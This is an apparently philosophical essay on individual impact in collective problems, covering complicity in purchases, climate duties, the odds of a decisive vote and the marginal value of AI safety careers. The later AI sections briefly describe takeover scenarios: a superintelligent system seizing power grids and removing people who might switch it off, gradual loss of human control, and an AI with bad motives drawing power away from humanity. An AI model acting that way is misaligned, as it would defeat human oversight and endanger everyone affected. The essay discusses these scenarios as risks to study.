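Katz defends a causal account of complicity. In Katz's example, Carla is looking at a dress in Big Box, a national retailer, when she learns that child slaves make these dresses. A million other people buy them every year, and Big Box would reconsider selling them only if sales fell below 10,000, so it will keep selling them whatever Carla does.

Katz uses Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin's definition of complicity. Roughly, someone is complicit if she voluntarily contributes to another's wrongdoing and knows, or should know, that she is doing so. The contribution must be causal but need not be pivotal.

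Katz argues that Carla's purchase meets this condition because it passes the NESS test, like the sixth person pushing the car off the cliff. Her purchase and any 9,999 others are enough to keep the dresses on sale, and those 9,999 wouldn't be enough without hers. Katz also imagines ten thousand strangers who each throw a rock at a man. All the rocks hit him at once, and ten would have been enough to kill him. None of the throwers was pivotal, but it would be strange to say that none of them caused his death.

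On this account, Carla isn't necessarily acting together with Big Box or its other customers. She wants a dress, and probably isn't trying to help run a business or signal demand. But she is more involved than someone who takes a discarded dress from the dumpster behind the shop, because her money goes to Big Box.

The NESS test also gives the right answer in Vending Machine. Three bars cost $12, and B's ten dollars plus the quarter make only $10.25. The quarter isn't necessary in any combination of contributions to reach the price of another bar, so C wouldn't be contributing to the rescue. Katz can therefore agree with Nefsky about C and still hold that Carla is complicit.

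But being complicit may not be very wrong. Lepora and Goodin judge how wrong it is by multiplying the badness of the main wrong by the size of the contribution, and although slavery is terrible, Carla's contribution to it is tiny. Katz considers what Carla should do if another shop sells a dress made by well-treated workers.

- If it is just as nice and costs the same, she should buy it.
- If it costs three times as much, and she is on a low income and needs a dress for her daughter's first day at school, buying from Big Box may be permissible.
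- If she can reasonably afford the higher price, Katz is inclined to say that buying from Big Box is wrong, but recognises that such a tiny contribution might not outweigh even a modest sacrifice.

Katz therefore looks for further reasons. One is integrity, since Carla should believe slavery is a terrible wrong. Another comes from the philosopher Julia Driver, who suggests that a habit of knowingly making small contributions to wrongdoing could make people indifferent to larger ones.

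Buying the dress might also be disrespectful to the slaves. Katz compares Carla to a shopkeeper who sells a knife to a man obviously planning a stabbing spree. The sale shows too little concern for the potential victims, even if the man never uses the knife. Carla's purchase may show a little of the same disregard, though Katz thinks this is more like an offence than a clear moral wrong.

### How essential the harm is

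Deontologists hold that some acts are wrong whatever their results, for example because they violate someone's rights. Budolfson argues in *The Inefficacy Objection to Deontology* that they too struggle to explain why buying factory-farmed meat is wrong. The farmer, not the shopper, mistreats the animals, and if one purchase doesn't affect how many he raises, it doesn't affect his profits either. Budolfson adds that people in Australia and New Zealand buy meat much as Americans do, but farms there generally treat animals better. He concludes that producers and government policy, not shoppers, are the main cause of the cruelty in the United States.

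He also doesn't think it helps to ask what would happen if everyone acted the same way. He imagines a stampede that will go on killing people unless everyone stops. Anyone who stops alone will almost certainly be hurt or killed for nothing, so the right thing is to keep running. In another example, he imagines two charities. Charity A does more good per dollar on average, but your donation would get lost in its enormous budget. Charity B would pass your money to desperately poor people who would otherwise get nothing, so you should give to B, even though it would be better if everyone gave to A.

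A general rule against complicity would forbid too much. Budolfson says that oil companies routinely violate people's rights, and that almost everything in the shops depends on oil for transport. If it were wrong to buy anything connected with serious wrongdoing, we could buy almost nothing.

He proposes that the strength of the reason not to buy a product depends on how essential the harm is to it. The more the world would have to change for someone to buy and use the product without that harm, the stronger the reason. There may be much harm behind a can of vegetables, but better regulation could remove most of it without changing the vegetables. Similarly, even if violent criminals control the avocado trade, growing avocados doesn't require them.

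By contrast, Budolfson imagines a skin cream with an active ingredient that manufacturers can get only by killing innocent people. One victim provides enough for 100,000 bottles. An ordinary cream works almost as well, but its suppliers and the oil companies behind them do just as much harm per bottle. Even if buying either cream would make no difference to anyone's suffering, most people would think it worse to buy the first. Budolfson argues that this is because the killing is essential to the first cream, whereas the harm behind the second is not.

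How essential harm is to a product may depend on how we describe the product. Cruelty seems essential to factory-farmed chicken but not to chicken in general. Budolfson can reply that the actual method of production counts, because he thinks harm is more essential to a product if the harm is an essential part of the scheme that produces it.

His proposal would probably give only a weak reason not to joyride, since the drive would be just as much fun if its exhaust harmed nobody. It also can't explain why anyone should pour a pint into the cart, because keeping the water doesn't depend on anyone's suffering.

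### When the harm will happen anyway

Nefsky doesn't deny that participation, complicity or character can give people reasons to act. She thinks these reasons can add to an instrumental reason in open cases like Drops of Water, but can't replace it. They may also explain why anyone should avoid being a cause of harm that will happen anyway, which she treats as a separate question.

In one of Nefsky's examples, A is certain to shoot B dead, and C, who knows this, considers shooting B at the same moment. B will die anyway, and in no more pain, but C surely has a reason not to shoot. Driver could say that shooting would show a bad attitude towards evil, and Katz could say that C would be a cause of the death even though the shot wasn't pivotal. Neither explanation requires the shot to change the outcome. Williams's chemist may also have a reason to refuse that doesn't depend on changing the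 outcome, and so may someone who is asked to help build dangerous AI when another engineer will take the job.

These reasons may also support praise without creating a duty. Budolfson thinks that when refusing a product is burdensome, refusing it for the symbolic value of doing so is at most *supererogatory*, meaning good but beyond what duty requires. Schwarz holds a similar view of diet, which she calls new ethical veganism, and allows that being vegan may be supererogatory, a virtue or an imperfect duty. A person who never makes any effort does wrong if being vegan is an imperfect duty, but not if it is supererogatory.

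Even a view as modest as Schwarz's needs a justification. If giving up chicken could never spare a bird, a defender of the view would have to explain why giving up chicken is any better, for the animals' sake, than giving up mushrooms.

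## Duties to work for political solutions

A person who doubts that her own emissions matter can still think she ought to press for laws that would cut everyone's. Sinnott-Armstrong held both views when he defended the Sunday drive. Johnson's *Ethical Obligations in a Tragedy of the Commons* (2003) had argued more fully for them two years earlier. According to Johnson, each user of a shared resource has a duty to work for an agreement under which all users cut back, but no duty to cut back alone.

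### Johnson's argument from the commons

Johnson starts from the ecologist Garrett Hardin's example of herders who share a pasture with X animals on it. A herder who adds an animal gets all the benefit, which Johnson counts as 1, but bears only 1/X of the cost. If she removes one, she loses 1 and gets back only 1/X. Her neighbours can also put another animal on the grass she has saved. If they do, the herders who cut back lose their livelihoods and the pasture fails anyway.

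Real communities often avoid this ending, largely, Johnson thinks, by talking to each other. A herder who organises can explain the danger, propose limits and suggest penalties for breaking them, while one who only removes animals does none of this. Once there is an agreement, people can be fairly sure that others will hold back too, and anyone who breaks it is free riding. The agreements Johnson has in mind are mostly laws and treaties, such as green taxes or the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The duty to work for them is imperfect, because nobody can say exactly how much time it requires.

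In *Acts, Omissions, Emissions*, Cullity (2015) illustrates acting alone with eight people on a beach who could save a drowning man by rowing a lifeboat together. If seven of them won't come, the eighth has no duty to get in and row in a circle. Cullity adds that a smaller group can sometimes deal with part of a large problem.

Johnson's own numbers cast doubt on his claim that no one person's use harms the commons. If an extra animal causes the herders a loss of 1/X for each of the X animals they own, the total loss is 1, which is as much as its owner gains. Johnson is more convincing when he says that restraint is wasted if other people use up whatever you save. But he admits that this mostly doesn't happen with carbon dioxide, since nobody has a reason to emit more because a neighbour emits less. His case against acting alone is therefore weaker for the climate than for a pasture.

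Johnson also considers a case in which many people each throw a pebble onto a pile that is crushing an innocent man. No pebble harms the man by itself and no one person can save him, yet it seems wrong to throw one. His main answer is that widely shared moral beliefs work like agreements, and people already agree not to contribute to innocent deaths. They have no such agreement about greenhouse gases. This can't be the whole answer, because throwing a pebble would still be wrong in a society where everyone approved of stoning.

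### How much political work?

Cripps (2020), in *Individual Climate Justice Duties*, argues that someone with a duty to promote collective action should act with other motivated people, without unreasonable sacrifice, wherever their effort would be most useful. In her example, a storm threatens fifty people on an island, and twenty people on the mainland want to rescue them. One big boat is the best option but can't sail in some weather. Several small boats can, but they are riskier. A woman whose skills suit her to repairing the big boat might still prepare a small one if everyone else is already working on the big one.

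To choose among groups, an individual must judge each group's chances of success, how the groups' plans fit together, and what other people will do. The research alone could take more effort than morality can demand. Cripps suggests making rough estimates and relying on groups that compare the options.

Maltais (2013), in *Radically Non-Ideal Climate Politics and the Obligation to at Least Vote Green*, asked for much less. If governments were likely to impose a strict global limit on emissions, a person who emitted freely beforehand would be taking an unfair share of the emissions still allowed. Maltais thought governments were unlikely to do so in time, and concluded that neither large cuts in one's own emissions nor heavy campaigning could be obligatory, since both would probably be wasted. Voting for the party with the best climate policy also has a very small effect, but it takes very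 little effort, so he thought it could still be a duty.

### Is a vote any less futile than a bicycle ride?

Johnson anticipates the objection that organising an agreement is itself a collective problem. He replies that nobody can take the benefits of your organising the way a neighbour can take the grass you save. This shows that organising doesn't defeat itself, but not that one more organiser makes a difference.

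Freiman (2023), in *Is It All For Nothing?*, makes this point against Sinnott-Armstrong and Budolfson. A march would have been just as effective without you, and one vote almost never decides an election. Voting well also takes more effort than Maltais suggests. In a 2009 poll, only 24% of Americans knew what "cap and trade" was, and Freiman thinks that learning about such policies, and overcoming one's biases about them, takes hours or even days. He argues only that if futility excuses people from cutting their emissions, it excuses them from politics as well, and he doesn't say whether it does excuse them.

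Budolfson tries to separate the two by adding a button to his stampede example. Everyone has one, and if more than half press theirs, the stampede ends peacefully. He thinks you needn't stop running, but surely you must press the button. Freiman replies that Budolfson doesn't give the odds. If pressing had a 1 in 60 million chance of working and took all Saturday, it would be much less clear that you had to do it.

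If fairness gives each of us a duty to do our share of voting, it suggests a duty to do our share of cutting emissions too. Björnsson's *On individual and shared obligations* describes what it calls the activist's perspective, on which we are obliged to solve a problem because together we can, and so each of us is obliged to help, at least if the chance of success is high enough. If driving less helps, this view supports it as well as political work.

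A better reply is that political acts can achieve much more when they succeed. Suppose that electing a certain president would cut emissions by a total of one billion tonnes, an invented figure. A vote with a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the election would then cut expected emissions by about 17 tonnes, slightly more than an average American emits in a year. If the president had only a 10% chance of passing the necessary law, the expected cut would be 1.7 tonnes, still more than the emissions from a return flight across a continent. A vote and a lifestyle change can therefore both be very unlikely to matter and still differ greatly in expected effect.

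Much of that larger effect comes from binding people who would never have joined voluntarily. Kahn (2023), in *Essentially Aggregative Harm, Restraint, and Collectivization*, adds that governments can choose one rule where individuals might each follow a different one, and can divide the burden more fairly. People who would hold back only if others did can also stop worrying that their sacrifice will be wasted.

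Laws can also tackle the cause of a problem by changing people's incentives, but they don't always last. An essay from IGCC (2025), a University of California research institute, finds some evidence that climate policies provoke a backlash among certain voters, which gives politicians a reason to abandon them. Any estimate of the value of winning a vote should therefore account for the chance that a later government will reverse the policy.

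Freiman's best point is that someone who ignores small chances in one case needs a reason to count them in another. Budolfson says a vote has some chance of tipping the result, but he dismisses the chance that one person's emissions will tip the climate, pointing out that putting a boat in the ocean raises the sea too. A defender of expected value counts both chances, and then has to work out how large they are.

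### The chance of casting the deciding vote

The figure of 1 in 60 million comes from *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?* (2009), in which Gelman, Silver and Edlin used polls from a week before the 2008 American presidential election. They multiplied the chance that a voter's state would be necessary for victory in the Electoral College, where each state has a set number of votes for president, by the chance that the vote in that state would then be tied. The figure is for the average voter, and the chance was higher in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado, at about 1 in 10 million.

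Suppose that the better candidate would benefit 300 million Americans by an average of $100 each, or $30 billion in total. An average vote for that candidate is then worth $30 billion ÷ 60 million = $500 to the country, and a vote in New Mexico is worth $3,000. If choosing the wrong candidate would do as much harm as choosing the right one would do good, a voter who is only 60% sure which is better should multiply these figures by 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. This reduces the value of an average vote to $100, which may not be enough to justify days of study.

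In *Why You Should Vote to Change the Outcome*, Barnett argues that it is rational to vote if the chance of casting the deciding vote is at least 1/N, where N is the number of citizens, and if electing the better candidate would benefit each citizen, on average, by at least twice the cost of voting. If that average benefit is b, the total benefit is N × b, and a 1/N chance of it is worth b. The number of citizens cancels out, as the size of the crate did in Kagan's butcher example.

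The blog post *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (2024) discusses a short proof by the philosopher Toby Ord that the chance of casting a decisive vote can't be much lower than 1/N unless the result is a foregone conclusion. Ord assumes that the probabilities of the possible vote shares have a single peak. If everyone votes, the reasoning goes roughly as follows.

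1. Let q be the underdog's chance of winning. The underdog wins at about N/2 of the possible vote totals.
2. If the peak is on the favourite's side, none of those totals is more likely than a tie.
3. So q is at most N/2 times the probability of a tie, and the probability of a tie is at least 2q/N.

In an election with N voters, if the underdog has a 10% chance of winning, a voter has at least a 0.2/N chance of breaking a tie. If we can also rule out the underdog getting more than 60% of the vote, only N/10 winning totals remain, and the chance is at least 1/N.

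*The Case for Voting to Change the Outcomes Is Weaker* agrees that people too hastily say voters have no such reason, but argues that Barnett accepts one key premise too quickly. The single peak is an obvious assumption to question. If the underdog could win only because of a huge scandal, a comfortable win might be more likely than a narrow one, creating a second peak on the underdog's side. *Why You Should Probably Not Vote to Change the Outcome* (2020) points out that a voter can decide her state's result without changing who becomes president, and that upsets are far less likely in some states than in Barnett's examples.

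The expected margin matters enormously. Suppose that a million people vote in a state election, and that a voter's uncertainty about the margin follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. If m is the expected margin and s the standard deviation, both written as fractions, her chance of casting the deciding vote is about

(1/N) × 2/(s√(2π)) × exp(−m²/2s²).

The table assumes that the better result is worth $100 to each of the state's two million residents.

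| Expected margin | Chance of casting the deciding vote | Expected value of a vote for the better candidate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 1 in 50,000 | $4,000 |
| 4 points | 1 in 83,000 | $2,400 |
| 8 points | 1 in 370,000 | $540 |
| 12 points | 1 in 4.5 million | $44 |
| 20 points | 1 in 13 billion | 1.5 cents |

The chance stays above 1 in a million until the expected margin is nearly 10 points, then drops sharply. Better polls can have the same effect: if the standard deviation is 2 points, the chance at an expected margin of 8 points falls from 1 in 370,000 to 1 in 75 million. A voter in a safe state is in much the same position as the customer who knows how many T-shirts Richard usually sells.

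People can also use these estimates to choose between political acts. Nye and colleagues recommend lobbying decision-makers, organising unions and getting voters to the polls in close races, and spending less time arguing with hostile strangers on social media.

### Does abstaining still matter?

Johnson gives three reasons to cut back anyway. Cutting back may make a campaigner feel better and help her persevere. It can also be a kind of pioneering, since people who manage without a car learn where public transport is most needed. And many people think it hypocritical to demand changes that you haven't made yourself, so abstaining may be necessary to convince them. Unlike integrity, this last reason applies only if other people know you abstain. Johnson warns that cutting back may be wrong if it replaces organising.

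Cripps notices a conflict between two ways of influencing people. According to the philosopher Holly Lawford-Smith, a sacrifice has to be burdensome in order to show that you would accept stricter laws. But people are more likely to copy a change that looks easy or enjoyable. Cripps cites a study of eating insects, in which taste and trendiness persuaded people more than benefits to health or the environment.

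This evidence is thin. It suggests that people copy an attractive example more readily than a dutiful one, but it doesn't show how many people one example reaches, or whether voters listen more to a campaigner who doesn't fly. The effect is probably much larger for a well-known campaigner than for someone whose habits only her friends notice.

Some philosophers think individuals should cut their emissions whether or not doing so is politically useful. Placani (2024), in *Individual Responsibility for Collective Climate Change Harms*, starts from Cripps's view that emitters are collectively responsible for climate harms, but argues that this responsibility gives individuals a primary duty to reduce their own emissions.

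### Binding rules for AI developers

None of these philosophers discusses AI, but Johnson's argument seems to fit competition between AI companies quite well. A company that delays a model to run more safety tests bears the whole cost, while everyone shares the reduction in risk. Its customers may also move to a less careful rival, just as a neighbour's animals eat the grass that a considerate herder saves. Johnson doubted that companies would voluntarily adopt costly environmental measures, because these would put them at a disadvantage. A rule that applied to every AI developer would reduce the disadvantage of delaying a model for safety.

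The rule would also have to apply to foreign developers, or customers could switch to them. Maltais thought protecting the ozone layer was easier than limiting climate change partly because it involved fewer actors and less powerful industries. AI may be a mixed case, since only a few companies build the most advanced systems, but they have a lot of money at stake.

Johnson's excuse for acting as before doesn't cover those companies. He applies it only to people whose own use is too small to damage the commons, and a leading AI developer might be able to cause a catastrophe by itself. Its managers therefore can't justify recklessness by saying that no law forbids it. Johnson also condemns firms that actively oppose effective agreements, so a company that lobbied against reasonable safety rules would be open to criticism even if competition excused some of its other choices.

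Rules might also arrive too late. Kahn thinks that when a serious harm is close and a political solution would take too long, people have a duty not to contribute to the harm in the meantime, as well as a duty to work for the solution.

Voters may help bring about such rules even when their votes don't decide an election, because politicians might respond to what they think voters want. But a law about AI might do little to prevent a catastrophe if, for example, it only restricts children's use of chatbots.

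A vote for safer AI therefore has to pass through several uncertain steps. Suppose that 300,000 people vote in an evenly balanced congressional district, with the same 4-point uncertainty as before. A voter has about a 1 in 15,000 chance of deciding the race. If the seat has a 1 in 200 chance of deciding whether an AI law passes, and the law would lower the probability of catastrophe by one in a thousand, her vote lowers that probability by

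1/15,000 × 1/200 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 3 billion.

The last two inputs are guesses, and the answer would be negative if the law drove development to less careful countries. In a district with an expected margin of 20 points, a single vote would have about 1/270,000 of the effect it has in the balanced district. A volunteer who persuaded fifty more supporters to vote in the balanced district would have about fifty times the effect of a single vote there.

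## How the risk of AI catastrophe responds to added safety work

The estimate for a vote relied on a guess about how much one law would lower the probability of catastrophe. Estimates for donations and careers need similar guesses. Because a catastrophe either happens or doesn't, it may seem that small contributions can't do much about it.

But the probability of catastrophe can fall smoothly as the total amount of safety work grows, even if the harm itself is prevented only once that work reaches some threshold, because nobody knows where the threshold is. Suppose preventing a catastrophe takes exactly 700 years of research. Then the first 699 years do not reduce the harm at all unless the last one is added. But if all we know is that the number of years needed is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 1,000, each extra year up to 1,000 lowers the probability of catastrophe by a tenth of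 a percentage point.

Owen Cotton-Barratt made this point in 2014 about problems whose difficulty we don't know even to within a factor of ten, such as building an economical fusion reactor or writing down a concrete description of human values. He assumed that spending some threshold amount D solves a problem completely, and spending less doesn't solve it at all. Because we don't know D, our estimated chance of success rises gradually with spending. Someone who learned D would instead see the chance jump from zero to one at that amount, like Kagan after the phone call about his butcher.

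### Sudden and gradual catastrophes

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two ways a catastrophe could happen. On the *decisive* hypothesis, it is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligent system taking over factories and power grids to make paperclips and removing the people who might switch it off. On the *accumulative* hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society until some shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Kasirzadeh imagines a world in 2035 with several problems that society could survive separately but perhaps not together: fake videos sway elections, criminals use hacked household devices to attack power grids, and trading algorithms set off market crashes.

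Kasirzadeh compares the accumulative hypothesis to climate change, where each emission seems minor. The hypothesis also resembles Kagan's overfished lake. The main difference is that the villagers lose nothing before the fish population crashes, whereas a rigged election is bad even if no collapse follows. The accumulative hypothesis therefore combines harms that come in degrees with a triggering case, as a warming climate with tipping points does.

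Under the decisive hypothesis, catastrophe is also a triggering case, but a single company might trigger it. In that case the harm isn't collective, though preventing it may still take many people. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that decisive risk can also build up gradually, because each slightly more advanced system adds a very small risk.

Vredenburgh compares an accumulative AI catastrophe to a financial crisis. Banks ran down their cash reserves for decades, but the banking system could still absorb shocks until the reserves fell below a certain level. Small failures therefore did not lead to stricter rules. If AI weakens society in the same way, people may see little evidence that safety work is needed until it is nearly too late.

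The two hypotheses also favour different kinds of work. EleutherAI's *Dynamical models of AI governability* describes an argument by Kulveit and colleagues that people could gradually lose control even if every AI system did what its designers intended. A researcher who made systems more obedient might then greatly reduce the risk of a sudden takeover but hardly affect the risk of a gradual loss of control. Someone who prevents one of Kasirzadeh's disruptions does some good even if society was never going to collapse, or collapses anyway.

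### Ten thousand careers

Suppose, using invented figures, that 10,000 careers in AI safety would together raise humanity's chance of survival by 10 percentage points. Each career would then raise that chance by an average of 0.1/10,000, or 1 in 100,000.

Suppose 10,000 careers in AI safety would together lower the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points, because there is a 10% chance that the number of careers needed to prevent it lies between 1 and 10,000. In the other 90% of cases, either humanity survives without any of them or 10,000 are too few. If every number in the range is equally likely, each person has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being pivotal, which equals the average reduction in risk per career. This holds even if she knows how many of the others will join, as long as she doesn't know how many are needed.

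Her chance changes if she has some idea where the threshold is. In the table, her uncertainty about how many others will join follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1,000. In every row, the threshold has a 10% chance of lying in the stated range, so the average effect is always 1 in 100,000.

| Careers needed | Others she expects to join | Her chance of being pivotal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10,000 | 5,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
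| 9,000 to 10,000 | 9,500 | 1 in 26,000 |
| 9,000 to 10,000 | 5,000 | 1 in 320 million |
| 1 to 1,000 | 5,000 | 1 in 320 million |

In the third row the threshold is almost certainly out of reach, and in the fourth others have almost certainly passed it. Someone should expect one more career to do very little if they are sure that making AI safe would take a century, or if they are sure that companies will manage it as a matter of routine.

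But they would have to be very sure that the threshold is out of reach. A person who gives equal weight to the first and third rows has about a 1 in 200,000 chance of being pivotal, which is half the average. She would have to be 99% confident that the threshold is out of reach for her chance to fall to 1 in 10 million. As with meat, the expected effect is close to the average when she is unsure how far away the threshold is, and few people can claim to know this about AI.

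### Diminishing returns

The first row assumes that the ten-thousandth career is as useful as the first. Cotton-Barratt suggests a different assumption for problems of unknown difficulty, that each doubling of the total effort adds the same chance of success. If x is the least effort that could possibly be enough and y is the most that could be needed, the chance of success by the time people have spent z is

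ln(z/x)/ln(y/x),

and one more unit of effort adds about 1/(z × ln(y/x)). The more people have already done, the less the next unit adds.

Suppose that fewer than 100 careers could not avert a catastrophe, and that going from 100 to 10,000 raises the chance of averting one by 10 percentage points, with each doubling adding the same amount. The next career then adds about 1 in 4,600 when the field has 100 people, 1 in 46,000 when it has 1,000, and 1 in 460,000 when it has 10,000. The last figure is the right one for someone joining a field of 10,000, and it is less than a quarter of the average of about 1 in 100,000 per career.

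The value of extra work falls slowly as a problem gets harder. In Cotton-Barratt's follow-up essay, that value depends on how good a solution would be, how much work people have already done, and how tractable the problem is. If there is an even chance of success by the time total effort has grown tenfold, the tractability term is 0.5/ln(10), or 0.22. If it would take a thousandfold increase, the term is 0.07. With the other factors equal, the next unit of work is still about a third as valuable when the problem requires a hundred times as much total effort.

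This reasoning fails if we know that success is far off. Nobody will send people to another star this year, no matter how many people start working on it today. If making AI safe certainly required a long and predictable task, such as ten years of testing, no effort that took less time could succeed.

Cotton-Barratt also points out that extra research usually brings forward a solution that someone else would have found later. This matters a great deal if the later solution would come too late. Suppose 1,000 researchers are working on a problem. An extra researcher who works for a year brings the solution forward by a thousandth of a year, or about nine hours. If there is a 5% chance that the solution would otherwise arrive up to a year too late, with every moment in that year equally likely, the extra researcher's work has a 1 in 20,000 chance of preventing the catastrophe. Norcross reasoned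 in the same way about new vegetarians.

### What recent models assume

Economists have recently begun to put the second curve into their models. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, treats the risk as a smooth function of total spending. In the baseline case, AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction over the next decade or so, and spending can remove at most half of that risk. A year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. If g is total spending in years of GDP, the risk is

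0.5% + 0.5% × 2^(−g).

In Jones's model, spending one year's GDP lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%, and spending a second lowers it to 0.625%. American GDP is roughly $29 trillion, so the first million dollars would lower the risk by about 1 in 8 billion. Cotton-Barratt's curve could give a much larger reduction, because it is steepest when people have spent little. Jones had no data on how effective spending is, so he tried values from no effect to a year's GDP removing 99% of the removable risk. He found that spending at least 1% of GDP a year was justified under most of the combinations of assumptions he considered, even if future generations count for nothing.

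Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models an AI company that divides its computing power among customers, research on more capable systems, and safety research. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces all later risk by the same proportion. In the main scenario, a month of safety research at the usual level reduces it by 8.3%. Returns diminish quickly, so a company that multiplied its safety computing by 20 would learn only 2.74 times as fast.

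Gan chose the 8.3% to fit example figures from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which puts the risk of an AI takeover at 75% if companies develop AI at full speed and around 40% if regulators cap the risk each company may run. Gan says that nobody has measured how productive safety research is.

The shape of Gan's curve may be more useful than the numbers. If H is the sum of the monthly risks over the whole period, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A discovery that halves H lowers that probability by about 6 percentage points if it started at 99.6%, by 25 points if it started at 75%, and by about 8 points if it started at 16%. The same discovery therefore does the most good when the outcome is in real doubt, just as a vote does in a close election.

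Timing also matters, because knowledge that researchers gain early protects against more of the later risk. In a companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Gan finds that moving computing power from customers to safety research, especially early on, cuts a 75% risk of catastrophe to 51% and a 25% risk to 14%. This is a reason to start a safety career now, though Gan allows that research may become more productive later, when there are more advanced systems to study.

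Other estimates also imply that safety work has a large total effect. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) puts the risk of takeover at 7% if international cooperation secures about ten years for safety work, and at 75% if there is almost no such work. But these figures compare whole strategies, and one researcher can't secure ten years for safety work.

More safety work might even raise the risk. According to *When is AI safety research harmful*, research that makes AI do what people want also makes companies more likely to deploy it, which is dangerous if it only seems safe. This worry is weaker if safety failures come in degrees, so that every improvement helps. The safety threshold may also keep rising, as it does in a model by Fudenberg and Koh that *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes, in which two companies advance towards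 it. If companies respond to better safety methods by moving faster, the methods may lower the risk by less than their inventors hoped.

### Work that only a few people can do

Averaging over 10,000 careers assumes they are interchangeable, like pints of water, but a safety plan may need several different things to go right. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* lists eight conditions that Google's April 2025 plan depends on, and says the plan fails if any one of them is not met.

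Suppose each of the plan's eight conditions has an 80% chance of holding, independently of the others. The chance that all eight hold is 0.8⁸, or about 17%. Raising one condition's chance to 90% increases the plan's chance of success by about 2 percentage points. If the other seven each had only a 50% chance, the same improvement would add less than 0.1 percentage points. The value of a person's work on one condition therefore depends on how well other people are doing theirs. If seven conditions are nearly certain and the eighth is in doubt, the few people who can work on the eighth may matter far more than everyone else.

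Some jobs are also scarce because of where they are. Greenblatt describes a scenario in which hardly anyone at a leading AI company cares about the risk, and a small team inside it has to work with limited computing power. If a team of ten lowered the risk by 1 percentage point, each member would lower it by 1 in 1,000 on average, a hundred times the average in the example of 10,000 careers. But like George the chemist, an applicant for such a job should count only the difference between her effect and the next applicant's, which could be large if few people have the necessary skills.

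### Repeated and one-off thresholds

Someone who eats 25 chickens a year, as Norcross's Americans do, buys 1,250 in fifty years. Suppose that each purchase has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of adding 1,000 chickens to a farm's production. The chance that she is pivotal at least once is

1 − 0.999^1,250,

or about 71%, and there is about a 36% chance that she is pivotal more than once. Any one purchase will almost certainly change nothing, but her diet as a whole probably changes a good deal.

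Someone whose safety career has a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe would need about 125,000 such careers, each aimed at a separate catastrophe, to have a 71% chance of preventing at least one. She has only one career, and a catastrophe that ends humanity's prospects can happen at most once. A million shoppers together will almost certainly affect how many chickens farms raise, but in the example there is a 90% chance that all 10,000 safety careers together make no difference.

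The expected effect is still 1 in 100,000, because the definition doesn't require anyone to repeat the gamble. But she can't defend relying on it, as a shopper might, by saying that her luck will even out over a lifetime. Whether she may therefore ignore such a small chance is a separate question.

The estimate is also harder to check. Economists can observe how production responds when millions of people buy more or less chicken, but nobody can repeat the next fifty years with 10,000 fewer safety researchers to see how the risk changes. Cotton-Barratt notes that we can learn from repeated tasks how results grow with effort, but we need to solve a research problem only once and may have nothing similar to compare it with.

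If the accumulative hypothesis is right, the contrast is less sharp. Someone who works on election fraud or power grid security faces many separate threats over a career, and she may well prevent some harm even if she has almost no chance of preventing the final collapse.

### A 1% chance of building the dangerous model

The same two curves apply to harm. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) describes a hypothetical developer who is about to deploy the largest AI model so far. She believes that models will threaten humanity's existence at some unknown scale, and she gives this one a 1% chance of reaching it. She cares a lot about humanity's future, but less than ten times as much as she cares about her career, which would suffer badly if she cancelled the project. By her own values, a 1% chance of losing the future is less bad than losing a tenth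 of her career, so she goes ahead.

Each model is either dangerous or not, but she doesn't know which, so she has to assign some risk to every one. Like the villagers at the lake, she can truthfully say that hers is probably not the one that does the damage. But she can't say that her choice hardly matters, because with about eight billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths. Her reasoning depends on giving little weight to other people's lives, and it would clearly be wrong by Kagan's expected-value argument.

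A record of harmless models may not make the next one any safer. Suppose the first dangerous model is equally likely to be any of the next 100. The first of these has a 1% chance of being dangerous, but if 50 turn out to be harmless, the 51st has a 2% chance. Unless developers have also learned how to make later models safer, they should be more worried at that point, though the record may reassure them.

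AI Impacts also gives a gradual version. A client can pay $100 for an AI lawyer or $10,000 for a human one. She believes the AI has bad motives and that moving money to such systems is slowly taking power away from humanity, but her own case adds so little that she picks the AI. Her choice is much more like buying a chicken than the developer's choice is.

The AI Futures Project gives the example of regulators limiting each company to a 1% existential risk per month, a limit it admits is enormously high. If three companies each ran that risk every month for 18 months, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 42%. Vredenburgh sees a similar problem for the precautionary principle, which is roughly the rule that we should avoid choices that are likely enough to cause very serious harm. A regulator who applied it to one slightly more advanced system at a time might approve each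 one, even though the principle would rule out the whole series.

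## Whether one person's chance of preventing an AI catastrophe is too small to count

Someone whose career has a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing an AI catastrophe will almost certainly not prevent one. But if the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people now alive, the expected effect of her career is

8,000,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 80,000 lives saved,

without counting any future generations. Critics of this kind of reasoning often compare it to *Pascal's mugging*, a thought experiment that *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) traces to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom. A stranger threatens to do an astronomical amount of harm unless you give him some money. You are almost certain that he is lying, but if the threatened harm is large enough, even a minute chance that he is telling the truth makes paying the better choice in expectation.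 Hardly anyone thinks you should pay.

### The risk of catastrophe and the chance of averting it

A common reply is that AI catastrophe isn't improbable. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) sets the mugging objection aside because the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. Thornley (2026) argues in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* that this reply confuses the probability of catastrophe with the probability that one person can prevent it. Suppose God will flip a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if tails. A stranger offers to make it land heads in exchange for your wallet. The risk of hell is 50%, but you still have no good reason to hand over your wallet, because the stranger almost certainly can't affect the coin.

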